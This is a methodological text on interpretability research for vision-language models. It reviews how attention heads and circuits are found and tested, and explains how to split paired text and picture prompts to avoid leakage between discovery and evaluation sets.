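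Kadir and Sonntag (2026) built their study around a split-half comparison, which the measurement of overlap between text and picture circuits lacked. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* examines attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the part of an image a question is about. Researchers usually find such heads by ranking them by attention instead of by patching. They ask the model about one region of an image, add up the attention each head sends to that region, average over many images, and keep the heads with the highest averages.

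Kadir and Sonntag varied three of the choices involved in computing this score. The images were six-panel strips of either comics or photographs. The question either gave a panel's position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the question tokens, or the answer tokens. They then compared the top 100 heads from each ranking, using 200 strips per ranking.

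| What changed | Heads in common, out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | – | 96–99 |
| Source of the images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Tokens from which attention was measured | 49 | 36–79 |

The middle column gives medians over pairs of settings. Sampling different strips changes at most four heads in a hundred, so 200 strips are more than enough for a stable ranking. Changing the question replaces nearly half the heads, and a researcher would discover this only by holding out a type of question.

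Kadir and Sonntag tested the heads on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that they had not used for discovery. In one test, they stopped a set of heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question fell. They then subtracted the drop for an unrelated photograph. In another test, they forced the heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid and measured how far the answer shifted to match that picture.

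They compared each set of 100 heads with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If a set beats all $R$ random ones, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the p-value is 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for the twelve settings tested. They therefore drew 250 random sets for the two most promising settings, which lowered the p-value to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

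In those two settings, the question named an object and attention was measured from the question's tokens. Blocking the selected heads from attending to the image produced scores of 0.116 and 0.126, while the random sets of heads averaged almost exactly zero. Heads ranked by attention from the last token scored no higher than random ones, although their ranking was just as reproducible. For the question about panel positions, about 98 of the 100 selected heads were the same in both halves of the data, but blocking those heads had no measurable effect on the answers.

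In the steering test, no set beat its random controls. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag point out that the papers introducing "gaze heads" (Gandikota and Bau) and "visual retrieval heads" (Park and colleagues) each used a single random set. The negative result may apply only to very strong steering. In a pilot with a much weaker intervention, one of the best sets scored 0.87, while its five random sets averaged −0.10.

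Prompts with new images can still be poor test prompts if the model can answer them without using the image. Kadir and Sonntag repeated their tests on eight benchmarks that shared no images or questions with the discovery data, and first checked whether the questions required the picture. Given four options and an unrelated image, a model that needs the correct image should be right about 25% of the time. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about figures, the model was right 73% of the time. In another benchmark, "1" was the correct answer to about 80% of the questions. Blocking visual heads can't reduce accuracy much on questions that the model answers without using the image, so a held-out score on them would understate how much the heads matter.

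### Four more studies from 2026

Four other studies address different questions. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* looks for components that make models report objects that are not in the picture. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for the edges that vision transformers use to recognise a given class of object. These models classify images and have no language decoder. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asks whether compressing a model changes which components matter. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) looks for heads that distinguish left from right, above from below and front from behind.

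| Study | Prompts for the search | Prompts for the test | Prompts for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dual-Pathway Circuits* | 1,000 yes-or-no questions | 400 others, plus other benchmarks | 100 others |
| Żukowska and colleagues | 128 images per class | Not specified in the main text | Not specified in the main text |
| Elluru and colleagues | 672 questions, each with an original and an altered image | No separate prompts described for circuits | No separate prompts described for circuits |
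| Stöhr and colleagues | Image pairs from three datasets | None described for faithfulness; half of each dataset for steering | Not specified in the main text |

*Dual-Pathway Circuits* divides its prompts most clearly of the four studies. After finding the components linked to hallucination, the team weakened them by multiplying their outputs by a factor of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They chose the factor using 100 prompts and tested it on another 400, where hallucinations fell by 40% to 76% and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues chose among far more settings for back-patching but did not describe testing their choice on held-out prompts.

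Even with a clean split, the result is imprecise. For one of the five models, LLaVA, the team also chose how many components to weaken, and hallucinations fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers out of 400. The selection subset of 100 prompts contained even fewer hallucinations, so it gave little basis for choosing between similar settings. In describing its data, the team also doesn't say whether the discovery and test sets share images. They could, even if no question appears in both, because POPE, the benchmark from which the prompts came, includes several questions about each image.

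The team then applied the same components and settings to AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. On questions about relations between objects, hallucinations fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. On questions about attributes such as colour, only two models improved noticeably. The results support a claim about objects and, in some models, relations, but not about hallucination in general.

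Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits using images that the model classified correctly. For the ablation, they cut the object out of each image and filled the gap with plausible background. In one model, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recognised their class almost perfectly. Circuits found for the same class from different samples overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, so the choice of images affected the result somewhat.

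Reserving test images would address that influence, but the accuracy score would still have a weakness because it uses only images of the target class. A circuit that labeled every picture "zebra" would score 100%, even on new zebra images. The evaluation subset also needs pictures of other animals. Żukowska and colleagues report that combined circuits for two classes could distinguish between those classes, which is some evidence against this problem.

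Elluru and colleagues rank a model's components before and after compression, using the same 672 questions both times, and count how many of the top 25 remain. They do not claim that a circuit is faithful on new prompts. They call their measure the Jaccard index, but all its values are multiples of 1/25, and some are impossible for the Jaccard index of two sets of 25. The values look like the share of components the two sets have in common. If so, 18 to 20 of the top 25 remained after compression. Elluru and colleagues held back 30% of their data, but only to test a separate tool for comparing features.

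For this comparison, a split-half check would be more useful than an evaluation subset. If two random halves of the questions had only 20 of their top 25 components in common in the original model, compression would have changed almost nothing. The choice of questions also favours the original models, because Elluru and colleagues kept only those that the original models answered correctly. Some of the changes they found may come from questions that the compressed models got wrong.

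Stöhr and colleagues used pairs of images in which two objects swap places, so that the same question has opposite answers. They patched each head's output from one image into the run on the other, ranked the heads, and measured faithfulness for increasing numbers of top heads. They do not describe using separate image pairs for ranking the heads and measuring faithfulness. In Ministral3-3B, ablating the top 7 of 832 heads removed more than 90% of the model's logit difference, an effect that is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of images. But those heads were not sufficient, and the model recovered half of its logit difference only when at least 71% of the heads remained.

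They did split the data for steering, which amplifies the signal in the chosen heads. They computed the direction of that signal on a random half of each dataset, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with five random seeds. Both images of a pair stayed in the same half. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model. But the heads came from the earlier analysis, which apparently used all the pairs, so the test half had influenced which heads they steered. Ranking the heads again on the training half alone would have removed this leakage.

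## Building the split for paired picture and text tasks

When a task exists both as text and as pictures, the same item, such as a scene, a sum or a person, can appear in both a text prompt and a picture prompt. Researchers who split the texts and the pictures separately will often put one of these prompts in the discovery set and the other in the evaluation set. This is harmless when they test a text circuit on text, but it weakens the test when they move part of a picture circuit into a text circuit.

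### Pairs on both sides of the split

Suppose a researcher has 383 analogous pairs, the number of counting pictures Nikankin and colleagues had for two of their models. They divide the texts 75/25 at random, then do the same with the pictures.

| Text prompt | Picture prompt | Share of pairs | Expected pairs out of 383 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Discovery | 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% | 215 |
| Discovery | Evaluation | 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% | 72 |
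| Evaluation | Discovery | 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% | 72 |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% | 24 |

About 144 pairs, or 37.5%, have one version in discovery and the other in evaluation, and only 24 have both in evaluation. Balancing the answers within each version hardly changes these numbers, because the researcher still splits the two versions independently.

Such a split does not leak discovery data into an ordinary faithfulness test. The search for the text circuit uses only texts, so a held-out text plays no part in it, even if the matching picture was used to find the picture circuit. The same holds for a picture circuit and held-out pictures.

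The swap test puts components from the picture circuit into the text circuit and runs the hybrid on text. Of the 96 evaluation texts, 72 describe a scene whose picture was used to select the inserted components, so only the other 24 are fully held out.

The leak can also be much larger in one direction than in the other. Nikankin and colleagues had 1,524 counting texts, of which about 381 were for evaluation. If every picture shows a scene from one of the texts, 72 of those 381 texts (19%) have a partner in picture discovery, but 72 of the 96 evaluation pictures (75%) have a partner in text discovery. The swap score averages the two directions, so it would combine a mostly clean test with one where most items leak.

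### How much the leak could raise a score

The leak raises the hybrid's score only if luck carries over from a picture to its text. A component might work unusually well on the picture of one scene and also on the text about it, for example because both have the same answer. If effects add up and vary equally in both versions, the expected inflation is roughly

$$\text{inflation} \approx s\,\rho\,g$$

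Here $s$ is the share of evaluation prompts whose partner was used in discovery, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a component's effects on the picture and on the text of the same item. The last factor, $g$, is how much too high the inserted components score on the pictures used to find them.

With $s$ = 0.75, $\rho$ = 0.3 and $g$ = 0.06, the inflation is 0.0135. Even a perfect correlation would give only 0.045. Nikankin and colleagues do not report this correlation. It is probably highest at the last token, where both prompts have the same answer.

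A researcher could hardly detect such a small effect afterwards. If faithfulness has a standard deviation of 0.5 across individual prompts, the difference between the hybrid's average scores on 72 leaked texts and 24 clean ones has a standard error of 0.12.

Leakage does far more damage when researchers train a model's weights than when they search for a circuit. A circuit search has much less room to memorise single items, since it only ranks the parts of a frozen model by their average effects. In *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training*, Weck and Serra (2023) trained a model to find the sound recording that fits a written description, using a collection of 32,979 recordings. Some test recordings had duplicates in the training set. The model ranked the right recording first for 52% of these, but for only 22% after Weck and Serra removed the duplicates from training. Removing the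 same number of random recordings instead left the figure at about 50%.

Still, preventing the leak has no drawbacks. The researcher can split the 383 pairs instead of the prompts, putting 287 pairs in discovery and 96 in evaluation. This quadruples the number of clean pairs and lowers the standard error of the hybrid's score on them from 0.10 to 0.05.

Splitting by pairs means that the text and picture circuits come from the same 287 items, so components that score well on those items by chance may enter both circuits and raise their overlap. A researcher can check this by finding the text circuit on half of the discovery items and comparing it with two picture circuits, one found on the same half and one on the other half. If the overlap is clearly higher with the circuit from the same half, some of that overlap comes from the shared items.

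### A procedure in eight steps

There seems to be no published standard for splitting paired tasks. The steps below follow from the requirements of the faithfulness and swap tests.

1. **Define the underlying item.** Decide what the picture and the text have in common, and give each item an identifier.
2. **Filter the items.** Write a trial text and picture for each one. Keep the item only if both fit the token template and the model answers both correctly.
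3. **Group related items.** Put repeated scenes, repeated people or landmarks, and near-duplicate images into one group.
4. **Assign whole groups to subsets.** Keep the proportions of the answers as equal as the groups allow. If there are settings to choose, include a selection subset.
5. **Build both versions from the assigned items.** Each subset then contains the same items as text and as pictures.
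6. **Draw counterfactuals within each subset.** Use the same pairing for texts and pictures.
7. **Check the first answer tokens.** The original and counterfactual answers must differ in the token that the logit difference compares.
8. **Record the assignment.** For each item, save its group, subset, answer, counterfactual and image file, along with the reason for any exclusion.

The resulting split is both grouped and stratified. Where the two aims conflict, grouping should take priority, because a slight imbalance in the answers is easier to see and report than a leak.

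An item can have more than two prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, pair a picture that contradicts common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, with a sentence stating the same thing. They ask the model either to rely on this evidence or to ignore it, which makes four prompts per item. They test on a separate split. If a researcher assigned each prompt independently to a 75/25 split, all four would land in the same subset for only 32% of items.

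### Filters that leave different items

Requiring a correct answer in both versions removes many items. Qwen2 answered 79% of the counting texts and 71% of the counting pictures correctly. If its errors in the two versions were independent, 56% of the pairs would remain, or about 215 of 383. If errors were also independent across models, requiring all three models to answer both versions correctly would leave about 12% of the pairs. The true share is probably higher, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, but it cannot exceed 49%, which is Pixtral's accuracy on the texts.

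If items are filtered separately for each model, the models' circuits may be found using different items. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. It kept a picture for a model only if that model named the visible colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked about that kind of object in general. The models' accuracy on the second question ranged from 18% to 56%, so the analysis could use at most about 83 pictures for one model and 261 for another. A difference between those two models' circuits might come from the pictures instead of the models.

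When a study uses several models, it is better to group all items and assign them to discovery or evaluation before filtering. Every model then starts from the same split, so no item is in discovery for one model and evaluation for another. This matters when researchers reuse settings from the first model on the next. After filtering, they should check the balance of answers again and repeat the main comparison on the items that all models share.

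Applying the accuracy filter to the evaluation items before the search does not cause leakage, because the filter gives no information about which components matter. It does limit the claim to items that the model answers correctly in both versions. The rejected items can form an additional test set to check whether the circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes.

### Which items belong together

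Weck and Serra turned pairs of duplicates into groups by merging any two groups that shared a recording. The same rule works for pictures. If picture A is a near copy of B, and B shows the same person as C, all three go into one group.

They also grouped recordings with the same date, recordist and topic, since two calls from one recording session have the same background noise. The model ranked the right recording first 27% of the time with only the duplicates grouped, and 20% of the time with the sessions grouped as well. The new split may also have been harder for other reasons, but the drop suggests that information can leak across a split even between items that aren't duplicates.

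Near-duplicate images are common. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, examined seven popular image collections and found test images in the training portion every time they compared the two. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set, and near-identical ones up to 7%. They turned each image into an embedding with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They counted a similarity of at least 0.98 as identical and 0.95 to 0.98 as near-identical.

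These thresholds are too strict for building a split. At 0.95, Ramos and colleagues found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed. They wanted to avoid false alarms. When building a split, a missed copy can end up on the opposite side from its original, while a false alarm only keeps two unrelated pictures on the same side. A researcher can therefore use a lower threshold and inspect the matches by eye. If the threshold is too low, though, chains of weak matches will merge most of the collection into a single group.

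Image checks also miss relations that are not visible in the pixels. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a dataset for detecting captions mismatched with their pictures, keeps both captions of an item in the same split. Its checks of web addresses and files found one image with a resized duplicate in another split. The paper acknowledges that two different photographs of the same news event could still be in different splits.

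Items made of several parts are harder to group. For example, every sum contains two numbers, and grouping all sums that share a number would soon put every sum into one group. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) deals with the same problem for pairs of drugs and proteins by assigning the drugs and the proteins to subsets separately and discarding every pair whose members are in different subsets.

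For trained models, overlap between training and test data can account for most of a good score. In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, four models scored 0.93 to 0.96 on the original split, where chance is 0.5. They scored 0.52 to 0.55 on the strictest split, which keeps similar enzymes and similar substrates from appearing in both training and test data.

If a researcher reserves 25% of the numbers for evaluation, a random set of 1,000 sums would yield about 562 for discovery and 63 for evaluation. The other 375 would be discarded because they mix reserved and unreserved numbers. These proportions are the same as for the independently split pairs. With sums, the researcher can avoid this loss by writing new ones from each set of numbers. Reserving 23 of the 90 two-digit numbers still allows 529 ordered pairs for evaluation.

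### Balancing answers when groups stay whole

The *StratifiedGroupKFold* class in scikit-learn divides data into folds, keeping each group within a single fold and the share of each answer as equal as it can across folds. With four folds, one can serve as a 25% evaluation subset. The data should have one row per item, not per prompt, so that each item's text and picture stay together.

The balance can be poor if there are few groups. In the documentation's example, 17 samples form eight groups, and one of the two classes contains 35% of the samples but makes up 50%, 33% and 20% of the three test folds. Joeres and colleagues proved that finding the best split under both kinds of constraint is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. For a few hundred items, a researcher can try many random assignments and keep the most balanced one. This choice is harmless because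 it uses only the answers, not the components' scores.

Some answers are too rare to balance. If an answer occurs in only one group, it can't be in both subsets. If groups are assigned at random, an answer that occurs in four groups will still be missing from a 25% evaluation subset 32% of the time. For numerical answers, the researcher can balance ranges, such as "five or more", instead of single values. Other rare answers can go into a separate test of new answers.

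Unequal numbers of prompts are easier to handle. Every comparison between texts and pictures should use the paired items, so that both versions have the same number of prompts and the same mixture of answers. Texts without pictures are still useful. In the counting task, setting aside 383 pairs would leave 1,141 texts, enough for three more discovery samples of 287 texts each, with 280 left for choosing settings. Comparing the circuits found with these samples would show how much two text circuits normally overlap, a baseline that the comparison between texts and pictures lacks. The samples should have the same mixture of answers as the pairs, because the image generator probably failed more often on some counts than on others.

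### Counterfactuals within each subset

The counterfactual prompt also affects the search, because its activations are used to score every component. Suppose a researcher keeps 96 of 383 items for evaluation but draws the counterfactuals for the 287 discovery items from the whole collection. About 51 of the 96 evaluation items would appear in discovery at least once as counterfactuals. Drawing each subset's counterfactuals only from that subset prevents this.

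The texts and pictures should use the same counterfactual pairs. If the counterfactual for the text about scene 12 is the text about scene 40, the counterfactual for picture 12 should be picture 40. Both logit differences are then between the same two answers. With separate random draws, the logit difference might be between "two" and "five" for the text but between "two" and "three" for the picture, and this mismatch could cause some of the difference between the circuits.

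Rai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each counterfactual from its own prompt, with a small change that alters the answer but keeps the number of tokens. The counterfactual belongs to the same item as the prompt, so it is always in the right subset. It also isolates the task better than a random prompt, which differs in many irrelevant ways. This works for pictures that a program draws, such as sums or computer-made scenes. A photograph of an athlete can't be edited in an equivalent way, so facts about people need counterfactuals from other items.

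The logit difference usually compares only the first token of each answer. The sums 56 + 14 = 70 and 48 + 27 = 75 have different answers, but in models that tokenize numbers digit by digit, both answers begin with "7", so the score would subtract the logit of "7" from itself and always be zero. Nikankin and colleagues checked for such pairs. If all nine possible first digits were equally common, one random draw in nine would fail the check and need to be repeated.

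### The five tasks

The table applies the first and third steps to the tasks of Nikankin and colleagues.

| Task | Underlying item | Keep in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The objects in a scene | All questions about a scene, reordered lists, several pictures made from one list |
| Arithmetic | The calculation | Both orders of a sum, all wordings of it |
| Colour by position | The colours in a row, in order | All scenes with the same row of colours, whatever the question |
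| Facts | The person or landmark | All photographs of it and all questions about it |
| Mood | The scene described | Descriptions or pictures with nearly the same content |

The objects in the counting task come from a list of 30 kinds, which allows more than 600,000 combinations, so exact repeats should be rare. To test whether a circuit works for new kinds of object, a researcher might reserve 8 of the 30. Sorting existing scenes would waste most of them, because only 27% of scenes with four kinds would contain no reserved kinds, and 0.3% would contain only reserved kinds. It would be better to make new scenes separately from the 8 reserved kinds and the other 22. That is easy for text, but someone has to check each generated picture by hand.

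**Arithmetic.** Every calculation is as easy to draw as to write, so every item can have both a picture and a text version. The answers should be balanced by first digit because the score uses only that digit. Mueller and colleagues write each sum in six ways, for example "Q: What is 13 plus 25? A:" and "13+25=". A researcher who does the same should put all six versions of a sum in the same subset. Reserving certain numbers for evaluation is a weaker test than it seems for models that process numbers one digit at a time, because even if 47 is new, the discovery subset will contain many fours and sevens.

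The texts in the **colour by position** task mention only the colours of four objects, because shape names differ in token count. Two scenes that look different can therefore have identical texts. Eight colours allow 4,096 possible rows of four. If all rows were equally likely and 1,925 prompts each had their own scene, a random 75/25 split would leave about 30% of the evaluation texts with a row that also occurs in discovery. About 8% would also ask about the same position, making them exact copies. Comparing the pictures would not reveal these overlaps, so the researcher has to group the items by their rows of colours when splitting them.

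For the facts task, Nikankin and colleagues chose one photograph per person or landmark. Any added photographs of the same subject should stay on the same side of the split as the first. Few names fit the token template, so Qwen2 can have at most 416 pairs, of which 104 would be for evaluation.

The photographs can also contain shortcuts. A uniform or a court can reveal the sport even when no ball is visible. The picture circuit might then recognise clothing while the text circuit recalls a fact about a person, so the two would not be doing the same task. No split can expose this if the shortcut occurs in both subsets. A simple check is to cover the person's face and ask the question again. If the model still names the sport, the photograph should be excluded.

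For the mood task, ChatGPT wrote 360 descriptions. After filtering for Qwen2, 232 remain as texts and 245 as pictures. The texts and pictures were filtered separately, so the number of complete pairs is between 117 and 232, which leaves 29 to 58 for evaluation. Descriptions from one language model are likely to repeat themes, such as children in sunny fields, and the researcher should group those that share a theme.

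The picture and text in a pair may also not match exactly. To align the tokens, Nikankin and colleagues cut every text after 20 tokens, and their example about a child in a field of daisies stops at "feeling the". If the image generator received the full description, the picture may show something that the shortened text leaves out. A person should therefore judge the shortened text and the picture separately. Brightness is another possible shortcut, because pictures of happy scenes may be brighter than pictures of sad ones. Including some happy scenes at night and sad scenes in sunshine would test for this.

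### Familiar and new answers

With balanced answers, a lower evaluation score can't result from a harder mixture of answers. But the search has already covered every answer in the evaluation subset, so the test can't show whether the circuit works only for those answers.

A circuit for colours could include one part that finds the colour at the requested position and a set of neurons that each promote a single colour word. A neuron that promotes only "purple" has no effect on prompts without purple, so a search on such prompts would leave it out. If the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.85 on familiar colours and 0.55 on new ones, the balanced test would show only the 0.85. A circuit containing only neurons for familiar words would also pass the balanced test, but its faithfulness on new colours would be close to zero.

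A drop on new answers does not prove that the circuit is wrong. The model may use a separate neuron for each word, and no search can find the neuron for a word that never occurs in the discovery subset. The researcher can add the new answers to that subset and search again. If the revised circuit differs only by a few components at the last token, the original circuit was incomplete but its general part was sound. As with new templates, the revised circuit then needs to be tested on answers that were not used in either search.

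Mueller and colleagues' benchmark contains both designs. In the name task, the sets share no names, so every test answer is new. In the multiple-choice task, the answers are the letters A to D in every set. A circuit of attention heads may work well on new names, because one head can copy many different words. Nikankin and colleagues' circuits include single neurons, which are more likely to contribute to only one answer, so testing these circuits on new answers is more important.

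When evaluation uses answers that did not appear in discovery, both the original and the counterfactual answer should be new. Otherwise, the circuit could score well just by handling the familiar one. This requires at least two answers reserved for evaluation and at least two others for discovery, so the mood task, which has only three answers, cannot be split this way.

The colour task can be split so that evaluation uses new colours, but the researcher has to decide how new they should be. If two of the eight colours are excluded as answers during discovery but can still appear in the scenes, 75% of the prompts remain for discovery. Excluding them from the scenes as well leaves only 32% of the scenes. The first option tests whether the circuit can name a colour it did not have to name during discovery. The second also tests whether it can process a colour that was absent from discovery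 altogether.

According to scikit-learn's documentation, balancing classes "solves an engineering problem rather than a statistical one". It ensures that every answer is present, but does not make the test more like the cases a researcher may care about. The balanced subset is still the better main test for comparing text and picture circuits, because if the test used new answers, a drop could come from either the answers or the modality. A second, smaller set with new answers can test how far the circuit generalises. If 100 or 200 pairs are too few for both sets, as they may be, the researcher can instead repeat the search several times and hold out a different pair of answers each time.
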